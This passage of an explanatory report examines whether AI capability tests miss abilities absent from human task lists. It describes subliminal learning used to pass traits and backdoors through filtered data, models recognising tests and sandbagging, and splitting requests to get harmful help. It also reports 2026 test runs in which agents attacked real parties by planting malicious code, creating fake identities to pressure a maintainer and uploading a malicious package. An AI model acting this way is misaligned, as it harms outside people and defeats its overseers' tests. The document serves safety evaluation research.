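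The evidence about human ability is also weaker here than in the retina studies. Gichoya and colleagues rely on what radiologists generally believe, whereas ophthalmologists tried to tell patients' sex and failed. With training and feedback, people might do better at both tasks.

In most of these experiments, researchers trained a network for the task they wanted to test. This proves that the images contain the information and that a machine can extract it, but not that a network trained for something else already has the ability, which is what a hidden competence would mean. The heart study is more relevant because it also examined networks trained to outline the heart. A simple statistical model could predict the patients' race from those networks' internal representations, although outlining a heart does not require that information.

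A test that scored only the outlines would not show this. It could still matter to patients, because a network that detects their race may work less well for some groups. Gichoya and colleagues warned that regulators had no strong procedures for detecting such abilities, though they did not demonstrate new differences in treatment. They recommended checking performance separately by race, sex and age. This is a human-valued test, but people had to suspect a problem before they would think of it.

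### Patterns in ordinary text and pictures

Some older experiments used tasks closer to what AI systems learn in training. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-Token Prediction* (2022), Shlegeris and colleagues asked people to guess how passages from the internet continued, one word or part of a word at a time. Even language models that were small for the time did better than the participants.

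People anticipate words whenever they listen or read, but hardly anyone needs to be good at predicting every word. A list of human tasks is more likely to include summarising the passage or answering questions about it. The small models that predicted words better than people were much worse than people at those tasks. A superhuman ability that the list omits can therefore still be a poor guide to what else a system can do.

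Ilyas and colleagues studied image recognition in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). Tiny changes to a picture, which people barely notice, can make a network mistake a dog for a cat, and researchers often regarded this as a malfunction. Ilyas and colleagues made such changes to many pictures and labelled each one with the resulting wrong answer, so a picture that looked like a dog was labelled "cat". They then trained a new network on these pictures alone. Almost every label would have looked wrong to a person, but the new network correctly recognised many ordinary, unaltered pictures. It could only have learned this from the faint patterns that the changes had added, so those patterns must also occur in ordinary pictures of cats and dogs.

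This is good evidence that networks use real information that people overlook. Relying on this information also makes them vulnerable, since anyone who can manipulate the faint patterns can mislead the network. A test with only ordinary pictures would miss both the ability and the weakness.

### Chess ideas that grandmasters could learn

People have studied chess intensively for centuries, so it is a good place to look for knowledge that only a machine has. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned the game by playing against itself, without studying human games. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut and colleagues (2025) tried to extract some of what it had learned and teach it to people.

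In "Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap" (2023), Schut and colleagues searched AlphaZero's internal representations for patterns that seemed to correspond to chess concepts. They kept the ones that differed from what they found in human games and that another network could learn from examples. They then gave four grandmasters positions in which the concepts mattered, showed them AlphaZero's moves, and tested them again on new positions. All four chose AlphaZero's moves more often than in the first test.

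The sample was only four players, and some of their improvement may have come from getting used to this kind of exercise. Still, the result makes it plausible that a machine can have ideas that are new even to the best human players, and that people can learn some of them. Chess is already on human task lists, but a test that recorded only wins would show that AlphaZero is stronger than any grandmaster without showing that it has concepts they lack.

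Similarly, people worked out why the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture succeeds and measured features of the retina that differ between the sexes. The description "alien" is therefore often temporary, because once people understand a new idea, they can write tasks that require it and add them to their lists.

### When the test conditions hide an ability

A system can also fail a listed task despite having the ability the task is meant to measure. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, distinguish performance, which is how well a system does on a task, from competence, which is what it could do under ideal conditions. A student who cheats performs well without competence, while a nervous student may know the material and still fail. Millière and Rathkopf think language model researchers readily consider the first possibility but tend to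 forget the second. They call the habit of assuming that failure always shows a lack of competence "auxiliary oversight."

Lakretz and colleagues tested people and language models on the grammar of difficult sentences in which clauses sit inside other clauses, and the people did better. In "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are rusty", for example, the verb "are" belongs to "keys", although two other nouns come in between. Andrew Lampinen then noticed that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received only the sentences. When he put a few examples into the models' prompts, they did as well as the people or better. They also succeeded on sentences with more levels of nesting than the people had faced.

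This case is convincing because the explanation led to a test that it could have failed. The people had also had practice, which weakens the possible objection that the examples taught the models the task.

A dispute over analogies is harder to settle. If ABC becomes ABE, MNO should become MNQ, because the last letter moves forward by two. Webb and colleagues found that language models could match or surpass the average person on puzzles like this. Lewis and Mitchell found that the models did worse when the alphabet was shuffled, and took this as a sign that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions in the new alphabet, which the models did badly unless they could run a program.

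Millière and Rathkopf find this reply plausible. People also have to keep track of positions, but they can look back at the printed alphabet, so counting may hinder them less. However, one could equally say that applying a rule to an unfamiliar sequence is part of reasoning by analogy. Whether counting is part of the ability or only interferes with it depends on how we define the task, and an experiment alone can't decide that.

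A model's answer can also depend on how much computation it is allowed. One experimental model can go over a problem internally any number of times before it answers. Millière and Rathkopf describe a puzzle in which someone puts glow sticks into jars, then has to buy larger jars because something was too big. Asked what was too big, the model favours "jars" after a few rounds but switches to the correct answer, "glow sticks", after more. A tester who stopped it early would conclude that it could not solve the puzzle.

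Two processes inside a network can also interfere with each other. Researchers trained small networks to do clock arithmetic, in which 9 + 5 makes 2. The networks developed a method that worked for any sum, but the test results didn't show it at first because previously memorised answers still caused mistakes on new sums.

These examples are a few years old, but test conditions still matter for the strongest systems, as GPT-6 Astra's two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3 showed. Test conditions affect the score on each task but not the task's weight, so the remedy is to test the same tasks differently, which doesn't require a non-human task list.

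### Demanding a human method

Millière and Rathkopf describe a second bias, "mechanistic chauvinism", which is the assumption that a machine that gets the right answer lacks real competence if it gets there in a different way from people. They argue that a language model can add if it has learned a procedure that works for any numbers, even if people use a different one. A huge table of memorised sums would not count, because it would not help with sums outside the table.

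This standard answers Maudlin's worry about look-up tables well, since it rejects them without requiring a human-like process. It can be hard to apply because a tester may have to look inside the model to tell a general method from a set of special tricks. Millière and Rathkopf recommend looking inside, but warn that a familiar-looking pattern found in a network may contribute little to the network's behaviour.

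They also consider the objection that we have to measure models against human thinking, because it is the only undisputed example of thinking with language and because models learn from text that people wrote. They accept human abilities as a starting point, but researchers can revise the list of abilities as they learn how the models work, and the final list might differ a lot from the one for people. This approach is attractive and would address the complaint that human concepts limit what a profile of abilities can show.

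Anyone can explain away a failure by blaming the test. Critics of a test should therefore say in advance which change would reveal the hidden ability, and then make that change, as Lampinen did. It is just as easy to credit a system with an ability it lacks. Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) introduces an interview with Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who co-wrote the study with the shuffled alphabet. Mitchell calls AI a form of "alien intelligence" and wants to test it with methods that psychologists use for babies and animals. One warning in the interview is the case of a horse from the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to small, unintended movements by its questioners.

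### Why the known cases can't show how many remain

People found every ability described here because they had a reason to look. Alpöge and Mathew were interested in a famous conjecture, Poplin and colleagues wanted to predict heart disease, and Gichoya and colleagues wanted to explain unequal diagnoses. Yampolskiy's list of things machines can do and people can't also includes recovering passwords from the sound of typing and using a light bulb as a microphone, and it is easy to see why someone would want to do either.

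The available data also limited what researchers could find. Hospitals record their patients' age, sex and race, so researchers could check whether a network recognised these traits. If a retina also revealed something that no one had ever recorded, the same method could not detect it. *Unbiased identification of novel subclinical imaging biomarkers using unsupervised deep learning* (2020) makes this criticism of training with labels, which can find only what experts have defined beforehand. It proposes using a network to find patterns in medical images without labels. This widens the search, but someone still has to decide which patterns are worth investigating.

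The chess study used a different filter. Schut and colleagues wanted to teach AlphaZero's concepts to people, so they kept only those that another network could learn. If AlphaZero also has concepts that no other network can learn, their method would have discarded them.

We can therefore infer little about the total number of missed abilities from the number of known cases alone. Suppose people have found eight abilities that their lists had missed. We would expect eight discoveries if there were ten such abilities, each with an 80% chance of coming to light, but also if there were 10,000, each with a 0.08% chance.

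Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking the fish in a first catch, releasing them, and counting how many marked fish are in a second catch. If both catches contain 20 fish and half of the second catch is marked, the lake probably holds about 40. Similarly, two independent teams could search for unlisted abilities and use the overlap in their findings to estimate how many there are. But the method assumes that every fish has a chance of being caught, so the estimate would leave out any ability that neither team would ever think of testing.

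It is also hard to know how often machines fail, because successes attract more attention. A company that announces one solved conjecture may have tried a hundred. The Cryptography Incident Review Group asks AI companies to report what they tried, which systems resisted attack and how much effort they put in. With that information, one could at least estimate how often a model succeeds at the problems people give it.

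The evidence shows that human task lists were incomplete, because specialists had overlooked tasks in their own fields that machines could do and they could not. At least one of these tasks mattered for patients. The evidence doesn't show that current systems have many hidden abilities. Yampolskiy thinks that most of the space of possible problems consists of unknown unknowns, and compares it to dark matter. But physicists infer dark matter from its gravitational effect on stars they can see. Critics who want to infer a large hidden competence need a comparable effect on something people already measure.

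An ability missing from a task list can still affect performance on the listed tasks. Unequal accuracy in diagnosis, an ordinary task that people value, led Gichoya and colleagues to investigate whether networks recognise race. Zhou and colleagues' profiles could reveal unexpected successes, which would be another clue to unlisted abilities. Following up such anomalies is probably the most practical way to find abilities that matter to people, but it would miss any ability that never affects a listed task.

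To estimate how common such abilities are, researchers would have to choose tasks without considering what people want, as Legg and Veness did when they generated environments at random. They could give people and current AI systems the same random tasks and count how often the machines do far better. This could reveal abilities that nobody had suspected, though many of the tasks would be pointless and the count would depend on the programming language used to generate them.

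## Whether dangerous capabilities may lie off the human task list

An ability that human task lists miss matters most if a system could use it to harm people. AI companies and government institutes test new models for dangerous abilities, but they can only write tests for abilities they have thought of.

### The safety worry as an argument

The worry about these tests runs as follows.

1. Testers start from harms that people already know how to cause, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network.
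2. An AI system might cause serious harm through abilities that no human job or exam contains.
3. Tests built from known methods would not detect those abilities.
4. A low score on such tests is therefore weak evidence that a system is safe.

Testers mostly start from known harms. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) compares the safety frameworks of 12 AI developers, which set out the risks each company tests for and what it will do if a model crosses a limit. Eleven cover biological or chemical weapons, and eleven cover cyberattacks or malware. Some also cover risks without a close human precedent, such as AI systems that automate AI research or copy themselves.

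The strength of the evidence from a low score depends on whether unlisted abilities tend to occur with listed ones. Suppose a new model has a 10% chance of having a dangerous ability on the list and a 5% chance of having one off it. A test that detects nine out of ten models with a listed danger then detects none in this model. The chance of a listed danger drops to about 1%. If the two kinds of ability are unrelated, the chance of an unlisted danger is still 5%, so most of the remaining risk comes from abilities nobody tested. But if unlisted abilities usually appear only in models that also do well on listed tasks, a low score reduces both chances.

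The abilities of AI systems are much more uneven than people's, so testers have less reason to generalise from a low score. Still, a model that can barely write a working program is unlikely to have mastered some unknown form of sabotage. The argument is strongest for models that are very capable overall but do badly on the dangerous tasks that testers chose.

### Missing from the list or hidden in the average

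Published test results can also hide a dangerous ability that the test covers. This can happen if a tester gives two models the same ten hazardous tasks and publishes only each model's average success rate.

- Model K succeeds 10% of the time on every task, so its average is 10%.
- Model L always fails nine tasks and always succeeds at the tenth, so its average is also 10%.

If the ability to do the tenth task is enough to cause a disaster, L is far more dangerous than K. The tester already has the data to show this and only needs to publish the results task by task, as in a profile of abilities. An ability that isn't on the task list is a harder problem, because the tester has no result for it.

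### Traits that pass through lists of numbers

The best-documented candidate for an unlisted ability is subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025. Language models often learn from text that other models wrote, and developers can filter this text to remove unwanted content. Cloud and colleagues found that a trait can pass through even a very strict filter. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) explains the procedure.

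1. Researchers instruct a model, the "teacher", to love cats.
2. They ask it to continue sequences of numbers, such as 378, 232, 489, 550.
3. They discard every reply that contains anything except properly formatted numbers.
4. They train a "student", a copy of the original model without the instruction, on the remaining numbers.
5. They ask the student to name its favourite animal.

The student sometimes names the teacher's favourite animal, although its training data never mentioned animals. In the original experiments, the filter removed between 23% and 38% of the replies, and each student trained on 10,000 of the rest. Nief and colleagues repeated the experiment with other animals. Their model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training and, with its standard settings, in up to 50.4% after training on numbers from a teacher that favoured wolves.

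The trait seems to be transmitted through a few of the numbers. Teachers with different favourite animals would write the same thing in most places and differ in only a few. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes an experiment by Schrodi and colleagues in which the trait mostly failed to transfer once they excluded the places where the teachers would differ from the training. Because the student starts out identical to the teacher, learning to reproduce these small differences apparently changes it in the same direction as the teacher.

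A fondness for wolves is harmless, but *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* reports that researchers have also transferred backdoors this way. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. Someone who checked the training data for dangerous content would see only numbers. No human exam tests whether candidates can pick up a colleague's tastes from such a list, and people presumably could not do it.

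In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested how long a trait lasts as it passes from model to model. They trained three copies of a small open model to prefer owls and used each as the first teacher in a chain. Every later model in a chain was a fresh copy of the original, trained only on numbers its predecessor generated. When asked to choose an animal, the original model never mentioned owls in 300 answers, while the three teachers always did. The first students mentioned owls in 55.6% of answers and the tenth in 21.1%. Vo and colleagues picked two of the three teachers because an unusually large share of their replies passed the filter, so a typical teacher might give different results.

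Their other finding is more troubling for safety tests. When Vo and colleagues left out the standard opening instruction that the model normally receives, the tenth students never mentioned owls. But on every question, the students' internal activity differed from the original model's in the same direction as that of owl-loving teachers. The researchers then measured how a tenth student's activity differed from the original's under the standard instruction, and added this difference to the original model's activity. The original model began to mention owls, even without the instruction. A test based only on the students' answers without the instruction would have missed the difference.

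Testers can also miss a trait that has transferred to a student model if they test only for the teacher model's exact trait. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports experiments with 30 favourite colours, in which students often became more likely to name a colour related to the teacher's favourite.

The effect is fragile, however. Nief and colleagues found it when they trained students with LoRA, which leaves a model's original settings unchanged and learns a small correction to them, but not when they trained all of the model's settings. The correction's size depends on its rank. For a grid of 4,000 by 4,000 settings, which contains 16 million numbers, a rank 8 correction has only 64,000 numbers to train. Cat preferences transferred best at rank 8 and eagle preferences at rank 64, while dolphin preferences did not transfer at any rank. The effect also depended on the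 opening instruction. The student that mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers did so in only 19.9% when the instruction named ChatGPT instead, and in 12.9% with no instruction.

Cloud and colleagues also found the effect reliably in models they trained through OpenAI's commercial service. OpenAI does not disclose the training method, so it is unclear whether the restriction to LoRA applies there. In Cloud and colleagues' experiments, the effect required a teacher and student that started from the same model or behaved very similarly. Vo and colleagues cite later work in which ordinary text, unlike numbers, carried a trait between different kinds of model.

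Subliminal learning may also not be a capability. The trait spreads as a side effect of training, and researchers arranged every step. None of these experiments shows a model deliberately using numbers to influence its successor. They are stronger evidence of a weakness in how people check training data than of a skill a model could use against them.

### Recognising a test

People can usually tell an exam from ordinary work, but exams don't measure this ability. It matters in AI systems because they may behave differently when they recognise a test. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use. In some experiments, models also did worse in evaluations than in other settings, a pattern researchers call sandbagging.

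Suppose a model acts harmfully in 10% of cases when it does not recognise a test, and never when it does. If it recognises nine out of ten tests, testers will see harm in only 1% of cases and may conclude that the model is ten times safer than it is. The score leaves out the ability to recognise tests, yet that ability changes the results on the tasks the score includes.

### Many copies acting together

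People can coordinate too, but unlike a model, a person can't be copied a thousand times overnight. Copies of a model have the same knowledge and tendencies, so they might be able to predict one another's choices without exchanging messages. They could also divide a harmful project into steps that each look innocent. Bengio and colleagues note that users can already sometimes get harmful help from a model by breaking a request into smaller parts.

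The number of copies can matter even if they don't coordinate. If each copy has a one in a thousand chance of succeeding at a task, and the attempts are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one of a thousand copies succeeds. A tester who ran one copy on the task 20 times would probably see only failures.

There is little evidence for coordination itself. Anthropic's alignment researchers include protecting another model among their examples of a model acting against a user's instructions, but one model helping another is very different from many copies carrying out a plan. None of the 12 frameworks that Bengio and colleagues compare lists coordination among copies as a separate risk, although a few cover loss of control or self-replication, which could involve it.

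### The case for concentrating on known harms

A defender of the current tests can point out that harm to people must eventually affect something they care about, such as their lives, money, privacy or power supply. An ability that never affects anything of this kind is not dangerous, however strange it is. Testers could therefore define a danger by its effect, without specifying how a system would cause it.

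Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a threshold for AI systems that speed up AI research. A model crosses it if, among other conditions, AI progress becomes twice as fast as the company would otherwise expect and the model's work is a plausible cause. If a year's research would normally produce the equivalent of a ninefold increase in computing power, doubling the rate would produce an 81-fold increase. A model could cross this threshold through a research ability that no one understood, because the threshold does not specify how the model speeds up the work.

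The incidents of 2026 also support this side. On 28 July the security team at AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems during a routine test of hacking skills. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that such tests run with open internet access and some safety filters switched off. Some of the AI agents had acted against real people and organisations. *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) reports that agents tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and created fake online identities to press its maintainer to approve it. *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that AISI reviewed 122 runs of seven models and found 19 actions outside the permitted scope.

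Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, carried out the attack on the open-source project. In October AISI published a study of why the model had done so. The institute classes the incident as a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they rely on.

The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports similar cases from Anthropic's evaluations. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left it online. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python code. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four separate runs.

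Human criminals break into computers, plant malicious code and invent false identities. The institute was testing hacking skills when the July incident happened, so the ability was already on the list, but the models unexpectedly used it against people outside the test. MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026) reports that AISI described this as "a shift in the risk landscape" because harm had arisen without anyone deliberately misusing the models.

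These cases are good evidence that known skills are the more urgent problem today. They are weaker evidence of how common unfamiliar methods are, because people are more likely to notice an attack that looks like one they have seen before. AISI's investigation began with a visible sign, the data transfers, and a method that left no such sign might not have been discovered.

### Familiar harm by unfamiliar means

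Even if every harm has a familiar effect, a model may cause it by a method no person would have thought of. Suppose a model passes a tendency to hide errors to its successor through data that looks meaningless, and the successor then writes faulty software for hospitals. The harm to patients would be familiar, but testers working from a list of human crimes and jobs would not have known to check the data.

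Even if AI testers score only the final effect of a model's actions, they still have to decide which tools and targets to include in the test environment. If they give the model a simulated network but no way to influence another model's training data, the test cannot reveal a danger that works through training data.

Watching for real-world effects avoids this limit, but the warning may come too late. Anthropic's threshold for AI research works because research progress can be measured while it happens. For a weapon that could kill millions, testers need evidence before the effect occurs, so they still have to study abilities and methods.

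### What safety frameworks say about unlisted dangers

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that tests fail to capture risks from using AI in new domains and for novel tasks, and that no one can easily predict whether safeguards will protect against "unknown unknowns". They also warn that the risks are not necessarily low just because a red team (a group that searches a system for weaknesses) finds nothing.

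Many frameworks rely on if-then commitments. For example, if a model can give novices real help with a biological weapon, the company will introduce stronger security. But an ability outside the listed domains meets none of these conditions, so it triggers no automatic response.

Anthropic's policy lists four thresholds: helping to produce known types of chemical or biological weapons, helping to create new types, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. Anthropic treats these as a minimum. The policy states that it is "not designed to be comprehensive" and concentrates on the catastrophic risks that Anthropic prioritises most. In its regular risk reports, Anthropic must state the criteria it uses to decide which catastrophic risks to assess. This lets outsiders criticise the selection, though it doesn't guarantee that anyone will think of an unfamiliar danger.

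OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, included a process for identifying unknown risks, according to AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*. The 2025 version counted a capability as risk-relevant only if the danger was plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. The measurability condition is hard to meet for an unknown capability, since nobody can measure it until someone has described it.

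OpenAI partly allowed for this by adding "research categories", including sandbagging and self-replication, for dangers that it did not yet understand well or could not yet test properly. These categories help only with abilities that people already suspect but cannot yet measure. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for legal compliance, takes its definition of the "systemic" risks it covers from Californian and EU law, but legislators also work from the dangers they know about.

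### Letting one model invent tests for another

One way to look beyond the list is to have a model write the tests. In *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, Lu, Hu and Clune (2025) call the model that writes the tests the "scientist" and the model being tested the "subject". The same model can fill both roles. The method repeats the following steps.

1. Keep an archive of tasks, starting with a few trivial ones such as repeating a sentence.
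2. Show the scientist a random sample from the archive and ask for an interesting new family of tasks. The scientist writes each one as a short program with instructions and a way to score the answers.
3. Let the scientist check its work, see how easily the subject solves the tasks, and adjust the difficulty.
4. Compare the proposal with the most similar tasks in the archive, and discard it if the scientist does not consider it interestingly new.
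5. Give the tasks to the subject several times. Record a capability if it consistently succeeds and a failure if it consistently fails.

With OpenAI's GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 new tasks at a cost of about ten cents each. The tasks fell into 25 groups, including puzzles, programming, creative writing and legal interpretation. GPT-4o solved a logic riddle with 17 clues but failed at some much easier tasks, such as three arithmetic operations in a row. About one proposal in five was still new at the end, so the search had not exhausted the new tasks it could find.

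Lu and colleagues had the results checked by people, who considered 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. The automatic scores mostly matched human judgments, with an F1 of 0.86, a measure that combines false alarms and misses and equals 1 for perfect agreement. The automatic judge was slightly too generous overall, and agreement was lower on tasks that people found very difficult. The lower agreement is an important weakness because an ability beyond the human range would probably show up in tasks that are very difficult for people to judge.

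The choice of scientist also affected what the search found. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 designed 2,873 tasks for GPT-4o, in 46 groups. Many of the tasks were stranger, such as inventing a language for creatures that live in dark water and communicate by echoes. Lu and colleagues therefore recommend using several different scientists.

Their method improves on a fixed list, but its results still look very human. The scientist model learned from human text, and its criteria for interesting tasks come largely from that text. The experiments also used only written tasks with a single reply, so they could not have revealed coordination among copies or an ability that develops over weeks. Current models would probably make much better scientists than those of 2024, but they could also propose more tasks that people cannot check.

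### Open-ended testing by people

Human testers can also work without a fixed list. Red teams adapt their attacks to the system they are testing, and some companies pay outsiders who report unknown weaknesses. Bengio and colleagues note that a red team's findings depend on its members, its instructions, the number of attempts it makes and the tools the model can use. A team of biologists, for example, may never examine the number sequences a model writes.

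Giving the model more freedom can reveal more, but it also makes the test more dangerous. The July incident exposed behaviour that a sealed environment would have prevented, and people outside the institute bore some of the risk. AISI has since changed its testing procedures. A convincing copy of the internet would be safer than the real one, but its builders would have to anticipate which parts the model might use. If the model recognises the copy, its behaviour may also be poor evidence of what it would do on the real internet.

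### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also use interpretability, the study of a model's internal activity, to look for abilities that are not on the human task list. Bengio and colleagues report that monitoring a model's written reasoning can be unreliable, so reading that reasoning is not enough.

Subliminal learning is a good test case because people can't find the trait by reading the data. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) shows that comparing a model's internal activity before and after training can reveal the hidden behaviour. Vo and colleagues also relied on a comparison with the original model for their measurements, but they built their owl detector from models they knew preferred owls, so a tester who had never thought of owls could not have built it.

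*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) proposes a way to isolate a hidden trait without naming it first. A model trains separately on several datasets from the same teacher. Each dataset changes the model in its own way, but the hidden trait should push it in the same direction every time. Averaging the changes tends to cancel those specific to one dataset and leave the shared trait. In the mathematical model behind the method, if the trait is at least three times as strong as the other shared changes, at most about a ninth of the average's squared size comes from anything else, apart from a small error.

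This relies on the strong assumptions that the trait appears in every dataset, more consistently than any useful skill, and that the tasks themselves don't require it. A dangerous ability that a model needs for ordinary work would violate the last assumption. For instance, a model that becomes better at finding faults in software also becomes better at finding faults to exploit.

After researchers find an unfamiliar direction in a model, they still have to work out what it does. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* identifies hidden traits by comparing the changes in a model with directions that correspond to words. This works for "owl", but an ability that people have no word for would be harder to recognise. Bengio and colleagues warn more generally that interpretability methods rely on major simplifying assumptions and can mislead people who use them incorrectly.

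### Deciding which findings matter

All these searches produce more findings than anyone can study closely, so someone has to decide which ones are dangerous. Lu and colleagues' method automatically summarizes its surprising results, but they still recommend that people review the tasks to find the most revealing ones. They want the method to supplement existing safety tests.

Reviewers would face many false alarms. Suppose a search finds 10,000 unusual abilities, of which ten are dangerous. If reviewers flag nine of the ten and wrongly flag 1% of the rest, they will have about 109 cases to investigate, about 100 of them harmless. That number may be manageable. Assuming that reviewers would recognise nine of the ten dangers is less realistic, because they may not see how a strange ability could cause harm.

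An automatic judge could read far more cases, but it would need a standard of danger that people had supplied or approved. It might also share the blind spots of the model under test, especially if both came from the same developer. Reviewers from different fields would help, since a hospital engineer and a banker can imagine different uses for the same ability. They could also ask the narrower question of which existing safeguard would fail if a model had a given ability. Subliminal learning, for example, would defeat a filter that checks the content of training data.

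### A wider search instead of a universal score

Universal intelligence gives every computable task some weight, but it gives almost none to tasks in complicated settings, such as a power grid, a hospital or another model's training data. A dangerous ability may be useful only in such a setting, so the measure may also miss dangers that a human task list leaves out.

The total would also be the wrong measure of safety, which depends on a model's most dangerous abilities. A single ability can be enough to cause serious harm. Models K and L had the same average although one of them could cause a disaster, and reweighting the tasks or adding more would not remove that problem.

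A measure of danger must also take people into account. Breaking a cipher that banks rely on is harmful, but the same mathematics would do no harm if nobody used the cipher. A test for dangerous capabilities must therefore define harm in terms of human interests, but it can include methods that are beyond human abilities.

To address this worry, evaluators need to search with more varied tasks, testers and conditions, and they need a procedure for following up results that fit no existing category. Companies also need protections that don't depend on recognising an ability first. For example, a model without access to a hospital's records cannot alter them directly, whatever unlisted skills it has. Developers have to verify such limits from outside the model, since Claude's instructions in the 2026 evaluations stated that it was offline when it was not.
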